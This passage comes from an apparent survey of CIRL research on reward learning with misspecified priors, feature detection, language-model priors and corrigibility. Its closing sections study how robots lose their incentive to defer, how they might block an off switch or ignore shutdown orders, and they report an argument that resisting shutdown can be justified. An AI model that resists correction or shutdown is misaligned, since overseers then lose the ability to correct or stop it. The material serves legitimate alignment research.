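Carey and Everitt (2023) warn more broadly, in *Human Control*, that CIRL agents with an inaccurate prior may ignore instructions meant to correct their errors. The same distinction qualifies this warning, because repeated instructions can overcome a prior that is too low but not zero, if the robot hasn't already done the damage.

### When should a robot disobey?

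In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue for letting a robot disobey some orders. In their model, the human knows her objective but sometimes gives the wrong order. They prove that a robot acting on the mean of its posterior does at least as well in expectation, on every round, as one that always obeys. This is because the robot can always choose to obey, and disobeys only when it expects another action to be better. If its posterior is correct, those expectations are right on average.

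Carey accepts the theorem but points out that a robot with a sign error or a wrong prior doesn't have the correct posterior. Milli and colleagues had already studied one such failure in simulations where the robot's list of features was wrong. In their standard set-up, the human chooses among 10 actions with 10 features.

A robot whose model included irrelevant features still did better than a blindly obedient one, and it eventually gained as much as possible from its independence. Its hypotheses include the truth because it can learn a weight of zero for each irrelevant feature. The irrelevant features also made it more obedient. A robot whose model was missing features disobeyed more often than it should have, and could do worse than if it had simply obeyed.

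In the extreme case where the robot knows about only one feature, the best of the ten actions must be the one with the most of that feature or the one with the least. If she orders one of the other eight actions, no weight on the feature makes that action strictly best, so the robot treats the order as a mistake. Each additional feature gives the robot more ways to explain her orders.

Milli and colleagues use this to test whether the robot's features are adequate. The robot obeys the first ten orders. After each one, it works out which objective makes that single order most likely, ignoring its prior, and checks whether it would have chosen the ordered action under that objective. If its features are adequate, its choice should nearly always match the order. If they often differ, the robot obeys all later orders. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimate. In simulations, this improved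 the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen those of the others in the long run.

The test requires leaving out the prior. A Bayesian robot might reject a sensible first order because its prior favored something else, so a mismatch wouldn't show whether its list was incomplete or its prior was strong.

In a repeated version of Carey's game with θ = 1, the test would catch the sign error, because the faulty formula never makes the safe action best. But the test would miss the error in another of Carey's examples. There, the human repeatedly chooses the better of two actions, but the robot's software records both as the same action and always performs the worse one. The robot predicts every recorded order correctly, passes the test and then performs the worse action permanently. The test compares the robot's predictions with the orders as the robot records them, so it can't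 detect an error in the recording.

### Noticing that nothing fits

A robot can also look for gaps each time it learns something. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, do this by having the robot infer β, the reliability of the human's choices, along with the objective:

b′(θ, β) ∝ π(a | s, θ, β) · b(θ, β)

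The length of the vector θ is fixed at 1, because only the product of β and the scale of the reward affects behaviour. If some objective explains the human's behaviour well, the robot concentrates probability on that objective and a high β. If none does, the robot spreads probability over all the objectives at the lowest β, which it can take as a sign that it doesn't understand the human's behaviour.

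When β is close to 0, the robot's belief about θ hardly moves from its prior. The method therefore protects the robot from learning something false, but leaves it acting on its initial estimate. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working alongside a person could instead stop and ask for clarification.

In a test of the method, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot could represent three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When the participants kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations made the robot confident of the right objective. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, a distance the robot had no feature for, the robot spread its probability over all the objectives at low β, as intended.

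The method failed when the two features were correlated. From a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot became confident that the person cared about the laptop. Other participants took paths that did not avoid the laptop. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence, but the robot still slightly favoured the wrong explanation.

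There were also false alarms. Lowering the cup at once best satisfied the robot's formula for staying close to the table, but most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked unreliable even though the robot had the right feature. With all 12 demonstrations, the robot found the right objective.

In a further study, 12 people corrected the arm by pushing it while it moved. When they corrected something the robot had no feature for, estimating β significantly reduced regret compared with a robot that took every push at face value. When the robot had the feature, there was no significant difference. Participants also reported less unintended learning from the robot that estimated β, but they didn't find it significantly better at doing the task or understanding what they wanted. That fits the method, since ignoring a correction doesn't teach the robot what the person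 meant by it.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish between two possible causes of low confidence. The robot may lack the right objective, or it may have the right objective but a wrong model of how people choose.

### Adding what is missing

Once a robot detects that it is missing a feature, it can ask a person to teach it that feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu and Tomlin (2020) have the robot request a new kind of lesson, later called a feature trace. The person guides the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak, for instance from above a laptop to a spot away from it. A neural network learns a quantity that falls along each trace, and the robot adds this quantity to its list of features. In experiments with a real arm and a simulated user study, this method took less data and generalized better than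 learning a whole new reward from demonstrations. A longer paper, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), extends the method to robots that learn all their features this way before they learn the reward.

Bayes' rule can't do this step, because it only redistributes probability among objectives already on the list. Someone has to choose an initial estimate of the new feature's weight, which further evidence can then correct as usual.

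*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes a method that lets people teach a robot a missing feature by moving objects. The robot's motion stays the same, so only the moved object can explain why the person now likes the motion more or less.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) deals with a milder problem, in which the feature is on the robot's list but the person hasn't taught it properly. Suppose someone shows a robot how to carry a cup past a laptop, and her distance from the laptop varies widely between demonstrations. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. The robot treats such variation as a warning sign, names the features it is unsure about, and asks for more demonstrations that take them into account.

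A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), rebuilds the prior before the robot asks the person to compare pairs of movements. The new prior keeps what the robot learned from the demonstrations about well-covered features, is flat for poorly covered ones, and is concentrated near zero for features that a language model classifies as irrelevant. In simulations with few questions, it beat the standard method by up to 30.8 per cent.

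Both methods need a list that already contains the right features. The second method can also nearly exclude one of them by accident. When the robot tells the person which features to consider, it assumes that her answer depends only on those features. If the language model has wrongly given a relevant feature a prior near zero, the robot gets no evidence about that feature from her answers, and its estimate stays near zero.

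*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) extends CIRL to an "open-universe assistance game", in which θ is a set of goals, written in ordinary language, that can grow, shrink or change, so the robot needs no fixed list of hypotheses. A shopper may begin by asking for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for 12, and later rule out dairy. A language model proposes goals that fit the conversation, removes unlikely ones and ranks the rest. In simulated shopping, household and coding tasks, this method served users' wishes better than systems that didn't keep track of goals.

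The system can recover a discarded goal if the model proposes it again, but it cannot infer a goal that the model never proposes. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that exact inference is intractable in their game, and they don't claim that their method converges.

### Treating a stated reward as evidence

Sometimes a designer writes down a reward function and forgets something. A robot that takes the formula literally is then certain of an objective that the designer doesn't have. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the formula as evidence instead. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a given reward if it leads to behaviour she really wants in the environment she has in mind. If w̃ stands for the weights she wrote and w* for the true ones, then

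P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · E[true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces there])

In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, because there is none where she tests the robot. Any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour there, so her reward formula is no evidence about lava. The robot's belief about lava therefore stays at the prior, which at least represents its uncertainty.

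To make use of this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to change how the robot plans. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to rewards of 10 and −10 for crossing a square of lava, and a detour would reduce its reward by 2. The expected reward for crossing is zero, so a robot that maximizes expected reward, as in CIRL, walks straight across. Their robot instead draws samples from its posterior and plans for the worst of them, so it takes the detour.

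In simulated maps with 5 per cent lava, this robot entered the lava much less often than one that took the reward literally. It also avoided lava in a harder version, where it had no feature for lava and saw only 50 numbers describing each square. But the same caution would make it avoid a pot of gold if it had never seen one. The paper suggests using the robot's uncertainty to ask the designer further questions.

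The method also requires a prior that gives some probability to a reward function close to the true one. If the robot described terrain by its colour and assumed that reward was a weighted sum of red, green and blue, probably none of its hypotheses would be close to the true reward.

### A prior that includes everything

If omission is permanent, a designer might try to leave nothing out. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli and colleagues recommend moving in that direction, because their robots recovered from superfluous features but not from missing ones. The drawbacks of doing so are very different for computation and for learning.

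Computation is the more immediate obstacle. Bobu and colleagues gave each of three features three possible weights, giving 27 combinations, or 19 without duplicates. Ten features would make about 59,000 combinations, and thirty would make about 200 trillion. In inverse reward design, evaluating even one candidate exactly means comparing it with every reward the designer might have written, and each comparison requires solving a planning problem.

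Approximations avoid much of this work. The robot that learned from pushes kept a single running estimate instead of a full table, so the work grew only in proportion to the number of features. But Carey warns that any practical system will need many such shortcuts, and each is another place where a programmer can exclude something that matters.

The number of observations needed can be surprisingly small. If all combinations start equally likely and every rival is as easy to rule out as the one in the earlier example, a robot with ten features needs roughly 57 observations to reach even odds on the true objective. With thirty features it needs roughly 171, so each extra feature adds only about six.

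However, a longer list contains more rivals that are hard to rule out. If the evidence against them is as weak as in the last row of the earlier table (0.005 nats per observation), a robot with thirty features needs about 6,600 observations. A prior broad enough to include every reward function would also include rivals that observation can never rule out, such as Armstrong and Mindermann's hypothesis that the human values doing exactly what she does.

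A broad prior that omits the true objective can be harder to correct than a narrow one. Bobu and colleagues point out that the more objectives a robot considers, the more likely it is that one of them explains any single correction reasonably well. A robot with three features may quickly find that none of its hypotheses fit, while one with thirty may need many varied corrections to rule out all its wrong explanations.

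A designer can get some of the protection with less computation by reserving some probability for the possibility that none of the listed objectives explains the human's behaviour. Bobu and colleagues' method does this with low values of β. This adds little computation because the robot doesn't need a description of what is missing, but without one it can't tell what the human wants instead and must ask her, obey her or fall back on its prior.

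## Where do working systems get their priors, and how much do the priors matter?

No system can consider every objective, so designers have to choose a prior. They can spread probability evenly over features they have picked, infer a prior from how people have left their surroundings, learn one from earlier tasks or other people, or get one from a language model.

An even spread is the easiest prior to write down, and the 2016 grid experiment used one, but it can still bias predictions. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, tried to predict whether Swiss travellers would choose the train, a car or a proposed high-speed magnetic railway. One of their learners started with a normal distribution centred on zero for the weight of every feature. Before it had any data on travellers' choices, it predicted 26 per cent of them correctly, compared with 35 per cent for random guessing.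 Centring the weight on cost at zero assumes that travellers are as likely to enjoy paying more as to dislike it. Averaging over both possibilities favours the options with the most extreme prices and journey times, which made the predictions less accurate in this case.

### What people leave behind

People arrange their homes and offices to suit themselves, so a robot can learn something about their preferences before it sees anyone act. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, turns this idea into an algorithm. For each candidate objective, the robot simulates what a person with that objective would probably have done in the past. It then calculates how likely those actions were to produce the state it now sees, and uses that probability as the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

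For example, a robot might find an unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room. If a person who doesn't care about the vase has a 5 per cent chance of knocking it over each time she crosses the room, it has only a 0.6 per cent chance of surviving 100 crossings. If a person who cares about it always walks round it, finding it intact multiplies the odds that she cares by about 170. But the room may look the same whatever she thinks about the carpet. If so, the robot's belief about carpets doesn't change, so the method still needs a prior to start from. It also needs a good estimate of how much people have used the room, because finding the vase intact after only 20 crossings would multiply the odds by less than 3.

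Simulating every possible past is feasible only in small gridworlds. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to work backwards from the present state to the actions that probably led to it. In simulated physics tasks, their algorithm could reproduce a specific skill after seeing a single state produced by someone who had mastered it.

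### A prior over houses

Most CIRL experiments have used about ten possible objectives or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible objectives. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, with help from an assistant that can't see the plan. The world is an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, and each position holds one of ten block types, including air. The objective θ is the whole plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 and each incorrect one loses 1.

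The program draws each plan from a collection of houses that people built for an earlier study, so the assistant's prior favours arrangements of blocks that look like houses. The assistant can help only because of this prior. Under a uniform prior over all arrangements, every position would be independent of every other, and the assistant could learn nothing about the fourth side of a foundation from watching the person lay the other three.

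Nobody can apply Bayes' rule to 10⁴⁰⁰ plans one by one. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a neural network with a memory, which reads the history of the game and makes four predictions: the probability of each block type at each position in the plan, the person's next action, the assistant's best action, and the total reward still to come. The assistant then plans by tree search, simulating many possible continuations of the game:

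1. It picks an action for itself that looks promising or that the search has rarely tried.
2. It samples an action for the person from the network's prediction.
3. It works out the resulting state, and scores both actions by averaging over the network's probabilities for the plan.
4. It continues from the new state until it reaches one it hasn't explored, where the network's prediction of future reward takes the place of further simulation.

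The search repeats this 100 times per move during training, and the assistant favours the actions that the search tried most often. The network gives separate probabilities for each position instead of for whole houses, which is enough to score an action because the reward is a sum over positions.

During training, the network plays with a simulated person, and the penalty for each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true plan. The average penalty is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies, so a perfectly trained network would output the Bayesian posterior, with the training houses as its prior and the simulated person as its human model. Nobody writes this prior down, and it can shift during training. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the network tended to overfit the houses it had seen most recently, so they also penalized it for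 moving away from its earlier predictions. Without this second penalty, the assistant built 18 per cent of each house instead of 25 per cent, though each figure has a margin of about five points.

The table shows how each assistant performed with a simulated person on houses it hadn't seen in training. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method that learns to act directly from rewards.

| Assistant | Actions by the simulated person | Share of house built by assistant |
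|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | – |
| PPO | 203 | 0% |
| Best version of PPO | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 27% |

Training on the right kind of house was not enough to make an assistant useful. PPO failed because most of its early placements were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. A version of AssistanceZero without memory also made no net contribution. Two other assistants learned from the training houses using methods like those used to train chatbots and code-completion tools. One predicted the builder's next action, and the other also imitated an expert helper. Each built only 2 to 3 per cent of the house, compared with 26 per cent for AssistanceZero in the same test.

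In one study, 16 people each built the same house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with the assistant that imitated an expert, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human helper. They rated the imitating assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human's at 4.0. They also had to place or remove significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one case, it built the walls too tall, the person broke one block, and it removed the other extra blocks. One correction was enough because AssistanceZero had learned from its training houses that blocks at the top of a wall usually belong together.

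The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the experiments don't show what would happen if somebody wanted to build a bridge or a statue. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare different collections, so their results don't show how much the prior matters.

### Priors from other people

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how much a prior contributes. Its system, CAPE, decides how a chatbot should explain, say, a medical or mathematical problem. It considers 15 features of an answer, such as humour or formal definitions, although each user cares about only two to four. CAPE uses other users' complete preferences to learn how preferences for different features are related. For instance, people who dislike a conversational tone often want formal definitions. It then asks a new user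 five questions and updates its estimate of their preferences by Bayes' rule.

Bose and colleagues scored the answers on a scale where 0 means knowing nothing about the user's preferences and 100 means knowing all of them. Giving everyone what the average user wanted, without asking any questions, scored between 72 and 82 in the four subject areas. CAPE scored between 77 and 87. Most of the benefit therefore came from the prior, and CAPE's questions added four to six points. A much larger language model, trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions, scored lower than the average-user approach in three of the four areas.

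When Bose and colleagues removed the learned connections between features, CAPE improved on the average very slowly, however many questions it asked, because each answer informed it about only one feature. The connections let CAPE learn from fewer questions, but a new user's answers test them less than any other part of the prior. After five questions, CAPE's estimates for at least ten of the 15 features still depend on them. If someone wants both formal definitions and jokes, which rarely go together, CAPE will probably leave out the jokes unless it asks about them. Bose and colleagues recommend letting users correct such inferences. All their users were simulated, and they acknowledge that real people are less consistent.

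### Asking a language model

A new product has no earlier users to learn from, but a language model is trained on a lot of text about how people choose. Arcanjo and colleagues prompt one for estimates about a new user, such as how many francs a 45-year-old business traveller would pay to save an hour. They ask for amounts of money because the weights in a reward function have no natural unit, so the language model would have no basis for setting their size. They then convert the answers into weights, place a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 around each, and update these distributions after each of the user's choices, using a version of the Boltzmann model.

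Arcanjo and colleagues tested this on real people's answers to six surveys, about travel, cars, beer and credit cards, and on a set of real journeys in London. Before seeing any of a person's choices, the language model's prior correctly predicted between 5 and 40 percentage points more choices than the prior centred on zero. They also compared it with priors fitted to surveys of different sizes. It did about as well as a prior fitted to roughly 6 to 40 people when judged by the probabilities it gave to people's actual choices, but only as well as one fitted to at most about six people when judged by accuracy alone, except for beer. On most of the datasets, describing the task without describing the person worked almost as well.

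Some language-model priors did worse than an uninformed prior centred on zero. One small model produced implausibly large sums of money, which made the learner far too confident. Its accuracy on the Swiss data fell by only five points, but its log-loss was 1.95, compared with 1.09 for the prior centred on zero. (Log-loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the option the person chose, so lower is better.) On the electric car data, an earlier method called AutoElicit predicted 41 per cent of choices correctly before seeing any, while the prior centred on zero predicted 49 per cent. Arcanjo and colleagues also cite research on bandit problems which found that preferences invented by a language model can do harm when they don't match the real ones.

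Evidence may not correct such mistakes if the language model also interprets the evidence. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* describes a system called GOOD, in which a language model proposes goals, then simulates a user with each goal to estimate how likely that user would be to say what the real user said. If the model is wrong about what, say, older travellers want, the same error may affect both the goals it proposes and how it interprets a traveller's words. Researchers could miss this problem if they used the same model to simulate the user in their tests. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues deliberately gave REVOIR a model of the user that differs from the simulated user it has to help. Writing goals in ordinary language is another safeguard, because users could read them and object to a wrong prior directly. Ma and colleagues count this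 readability as an advantage of their approach.

### The same evidence under different priors

Researchers have rarely varied a system's prior while keeping the evidence the same, but Arcanjo and colleagues did. For 100 people in each dataset, they revealed choices one at a time and tested every learner on three other choices by the same person. The table below shows some of their results for the Swiss travellers. All five priors are based on a language model's answers and differ mainly in how much uncertainty they place around those answers. Each entry gives the percentage of correct predictions, with the log-loss in brackets.

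| Uncertainty around the answers | No choices seen | After 1 | After 3 | After 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The spread of eight repeated answers | 70.1 (0.82) | 70.4 (0.81) | 71.5 (0.79) | 72.1 (0.77) |
| The range the model stated | 66.5 (0.88) | 67.1 (0.88) | 68.5 (0.86) | 70.1 (0.84) |
| Standard deviation of 1 | 62.5 (0.85) | 64.7 (0.78) | 68.8 (0.69) | 72.4 (0.62) |
| The stated range, widened 16 times | 54.7 (0.98) | 62.1 (0.84) | 70.3 (0.70) | 72.8 (0.62) |
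| The stated range, widened 64 times | 42.3 (1.03) | 60.7 (0.92) | 67.8 (0.80) | 71.6 (0.72) |

Before the first choice, the best and worst accuracy are 28 points apart. The gap falls to 10 points after one choice, 4 after three and 3 after six. If the robot only has to pick the most likely option, its prior has almost washed out after six choices. But the gap in log-loss is about 0.2 both at the start and after six choices, so the robots still assign different probabilities to the options. Their actions converge before their beliefs do, as in the office-supplies example.

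A robot with either of the first two priors in the table does well at the start but hardly learns. A normal prior has the same weight as a number of observations equal to the inverse square of its standard deviation, so making it 16 times narrower gives it 256 times as much weight.

Suppose a robot is estimating how much a traveller would pay to save an hour, and each observation is typically off by 30 francs. A cautious prior carries as much weight as two observations, and a confident one as much as 200. The table gives the robot's typical error after ten observations.

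| | Prior centred on the truth | Prior centred 40 francs away |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8 francs | 10 francs |
| Confident | 0.5 francs | 38 francs |

Here, confidence saves the robot about 7 francs of error if the prior is right and costs it about 28 if the prior is wrong. This is consistent with the earlier result that the delay grows only with the logarithm of the odds, because a prior that looks reasonable can still give the truth an extremely small probability. The true value is about 19 standard deviations from the centre of the confident prior, so the prior's density there is lower by a factor of about e¹⁷⁸.

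Arcanjo and colleagues also tested four priors, each combining one of two centres with one of two spreads. The centre came from either the language model or a survey of other people. The spread was either a standard deviation of 1 for every weight or the spread found in the survey, which includes correlations, such as whether people who dislike one cost also dislike another. The next table shows by how many percentage points the survey's centre beat the language model's with each spread.

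| Dataset | Choices seen | Lead with standard deviation of 1, before and after | Lead with the survey's spread, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss travel | 6 | 6.3, then 4.1 | 4.2, then 3.2 |
| London journeys | 3 | 10.4, then 1.8 | 10.3, then 0.6 |
| Cars, US | 12 | 12.3, then 3.9 | 10.6, then 2.5 |
| Cars, China | 12 | 6.3, then 0.3 | 7.1, then 0.6 |
| Electric cars | 3 | 11.4, then 4.5 | 11.1, then 3.4 |
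| Beer | 5 | −3.2, then 1.4 | −1.0, then −0.1 |
| Credit cards | 11 | 11.6, then 4.5 | 10.4, then 0.4 |

Where the prior is centred matters most at the start, when almost everything depends on it, but its spread matters more later. In the credit card data, a poor centre still loses the robot 4.5 points after 11 choices if the prior treats every weight as independent, but only 0.4 points if it includes how people's preferences vary together. A designer who can get only one part of the prior right might therefore do better to focus on the spread, provided the robot will see enough choices and its first few mistakes do little harm.

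These learners only predicted choices. They didn't act or ask questions, so a bad prior couldn't reduce the evidence they received, as it can in a CIRL game.

### Networks that imitate updating

CAPE and Agentic-Priors apply Bayes' rule explicitly, so the convergence theorems cover them when the theorems' assumptions hold. Other systems learn to output updated probabilities without applying Bayes' rule. *MindZero* (2026) trains a multimodal language model to list a person's possible goals with a probability for each, because exact inference would require planning under an unlimited number of hypotheses.

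A system can give the right answers in training without having learned the rule behind them. According to *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), language models trained to imitate a Bayesian assistant can make the same choices it would. But the paper notes that many different beliefs lead to the same choice, so matching choices don't prove that the model holds the right beliefs or derives its choices from them. Two models could agree about every user in the training data but react quite differently to an unusual one.

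Arcanjo and colleagues compared a Bayesian learner, which updated explicitly, with a language model that predicted a person's next choice directly from their past ones. On four of the seven datasets, the language model fell further behind the Bayesian learner as choices accumulated, by up to 17 points. On the other three, it improved about as fast but started lower.

Imitation also has an advantage over exact Bayesian inference, which would permanently rule out every new house if its prior contained only AssistanceZero's training houses. The network helped people build new houses because it had learned general patterns instead of memorizing a list. It also gives every block type some probability at every position, so it never rules out a bridge completely. An exact Bayesian could recover if its prior gave the bridge any probability. But the network has learned to respond only to people building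 houses, so when someone starts a bridge, each block she places won't necessarily raise the probability it gives to the rest of the bridge.

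## If the robot does learn the objective, will it still accept correction?

If a robot has learned the wrong objective, a person can limit the damage by stopping it, provided that it lets her. Researchers call a robot corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown without resisting. CIRL seems to make a robot corrigible automatically, because a robot that doesn't know what the human wants has a reason to let her decide, but this reason weakens as the robot learns. A designer who hopes that a bad prior will wash out therefore also has to consider whether the robot will still defer once it has.

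### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study deference in a game with a single decision. A robot is considering an action worth U to the human. She knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- act at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of U;
- switch itself off, for a payoff of 0;
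- propose the action and wait, so that the human can allow it (for U) or switch the robot off (for 0).

A rational human allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)], and the better of the other two options is worth max(E[U], 0). The robot's gain from deferring is the difference:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Theorem 1 of the paper is that Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The reasoning is the same as for the value of information, because the robot learns the sign of U from the human's decision and loses nothing by doing so.

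Suppose U is +3 with probability 0.6 and −2 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0 in expectation. Waiting is worth 1.8, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm, so deferring gains 0.8. If the robot has learned enough to put the probability of +3 at 0.99, acting is worth 2.95 and waiting 2.97, so deferring gains only 0.02. A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring, so it is indifferent between deferring and deciding for itself.

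This depends on the human pressing the switch for a reason. If she pressed it at random, a robot that waited for her would sometimes act and sometimes be switched off, which can't be better than always choosing the better of the two. Real people's choices are partly reasoned and partly random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

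Suppose the human makes the wrong choice 10 per cent of the time. If the robot puts the probability that the action is good at 0.6, waiting is worth 1.54, still more than the 1.0 from acting. At 0.99, waiting is worth 2.67 and acting 2.95, so the robot acts without waiting for her. If she pressed the switch anyway, the robot would still be 92 per cent sure that the action was good and would expect 2.58 from taking it. She would have to press three times, each a separate judgement, before the robot agreed that it should not act.

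### When learning ends deference

Write p for the robot's probability that the action is good and e for the human's error rate. Waiting avoids a loss of 2 whenever the human correctly blocks a bad action, and forgoes a gain of 3 whenever she wrongly blocks a good one. The robot therefore prefers waiting to acting only if

2(1 − p)(1 − e) > 3pe

The table shows how soon a robot passes this point if it starts at 60 per cent, the action is in fact good, and the evidence is as strong as in the earlier worked example (0.193 nats per observation).

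| Human's error rate | Confidence above which the robot stops deferring | Average observations to get there |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 7 |
| 1% | 98.5% | 20 |
| 0.1% | 99.85% | 32 |
| 0 | Never | – |

If the human is ten times more reliable, the robot keeps deferring for only about 12 more observations. Teaching can make it stop much sooner, since a single lesson from an almost perfectly rational human can leave a pragmatic robot nearly certain of the goal.

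*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version where the human signals her preferences and the robot estimates her utilities from the signal. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables its switch. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. One question in the paper is whether designers could choose priors that favour deference from the start.

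In the example, such a prior can't help for long. With an error rate of 10 per cent, the robot waits only if p is between 7 and 86 per cent. Below that range it switches itself off without asking, because it expects the human to approve too many bad actions. The robot defers longest if its prior is at the bottom of the range, and even then it reaches the top after about 23 observations on average. This limit doesn't depend on the payoffs, because the odds at the top of the range are always ((1 − e)/e)² times those at the bottom, or 81 times for an error rate of 10 per cent.

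Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern when the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Their Theorem 2 gives the gain from deferring as

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′ is its slope, which measures how closely her choices follow U. P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. As the robot learns, σ² shrinks and the first term disappears. The second remains, because a fallible human sometimes overrules a robot that is right. Unless μ is zero, the gain therefore eventually becomes negative.

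Even with a perfectly rational human, the robot's incentive to accept correction falls quickly as its uncertainty shrinks. With μ = 1, the incentive is 0.083 when σ is 1 and 0.004 when σ is 0.5, a drop by a factor of about twenty. By the earlier rule that uncertainty shrinks like 1/√n, halving σ takes four times as much data.

A designer could keep the robot artificially uncertain, for instance by making it treat the human's signals as noisier than they are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this and found that the robot's incentive to wait rose but its usefulness fell. It was most useful when its uncertainty matched that of a correct Bayesian update. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, so they expect oversight to be harder to preserve in robots that make complex decisions.

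### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only by letting the human decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and then choose. Critics of CIRL have developed this into a general objection called the problem of fully updated deference.

Suppose a robot is considering several possible objectives and believes that the human knows the true one. If she reaches for the off switch, the robot should infer that its current guess is wrong, and letting her take over might be a good choice. But it can also stay on and observe her until it can learn nothing more from her behaviour, then pursue the objective it has inferred. If the robot is much more capable than she is, it will expect this plan to produce better results whichever objective is true. Once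 it has finished learning, it has no further reason to defer to her.

The critics add that even while the robot is still learning, it has a reason to stop the human from switching it off if it can predict that it will later know enough to manage without her. For the robot that is 60 per cent sure its action is good, with a human who makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 1.54. Suppose the robot could instead block the switch and study her until it knew the sign of U, at a loss of 0.1. This is worth 1.8 − 0.1 = 1.7, so the robot blocks the switch, though it would have deferred if that were its only way to learn.

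Making the robot's uncertainty impossible to resolve, so that its prior never washes out, wouldn't preserve deference either. If the human's behaviour reveals nothing about some question, neither does her pressing the switch, so the robot has no reason to consult her on it. It acts on the average of the objectives it can't rule out. In the office-supplies game, a robot that can never learn whether the human wants paperclips or staples can still make 50 of each, which is worth 50 to her in either case. If it let her switch it off, she would have only the two items she makes herself.

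Defenders of CIRL reply that the robot may be right to resist. Suppose its prior includes the true objective and its model of the human is correct. If it has learned everything it can and still concludes that a shutdown would leave the human worse off, it is probably right, and by her own standards she should want it to continue. If the robot is mistaken, the problem is the mistake rather than the resistance, and more capable robots should make fewer mistakes. On this view, the real dangers are a prior that excludes the true objective and commercial pressure to make systems powerful before their beliefs are accurate.

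The critics answer that greater intelligence doesn't correct every mistake. A robot uses its prior and its model of the human to judge whether it is mistaken, and if those are wrong, it can reach a false conclusion even if its reasoning is valid. This is why Carey's robot with the wrong sign in its formula ignored the order to shut down.

A more conciliatory view is that the two sides disagree about whether anyone can build a learning procedure that gives the right answer given unlimited data. With such a procedure, a robot that stops deferring does little harm. But many researchers doubt that they will get the procedure right, and want corrigibility in the hope that it will protect people if they don't. Uncertainty about the objective offers poor protection because the robot loses it as it gathers data, even if the procedure is faulty. The uncertainty could still be useful if it lasts a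 long time, or if models of human behaviour improve fast enough to keep up with the systems that use them.

Several of the failures in earlier sections support the critics on this point. The robot that mistook a tea lover's habit for a preference became 99 per cent sure that she wanted coffee. If it assumed that her objections were wrong 10 per cent of the time, it would still be 92 per cent sure after she objected. It would ignore her objection because its prior, which was correct, had washed out.

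### More rounds, mistakes and costly questions

Even while the robot is still uncertain about the objective, whether it defers to the human depends on how the game is set up. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) relax three assumptions of the off-switch game in turn and look for a fix in each case.

The first assumption is that the game lasts one round. Suppose instead that it lasts 100 rounds and the robot has two actions. It proposes the first, and the human, who is perfectly rational, tells it to switch off. The robot infers that the first action is worse than doing nothing, but it learns nothing about the second. Suppose the second action has a one in ten chance of being worth 1 per round and is otherwise harmful. The robot could propose it in the next round, and the human could veto it if it is harmful, so the robot expects to gain 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 by staying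 on. It therefore ignores the order and stays on, doing nothing for the rest of the round.

The fix is to let the human say "wait" as well as "go ahead" and "switch off". She can then use "wait" to ask for another proposal, so "switch off" means that she expects nothing good from any proposal.

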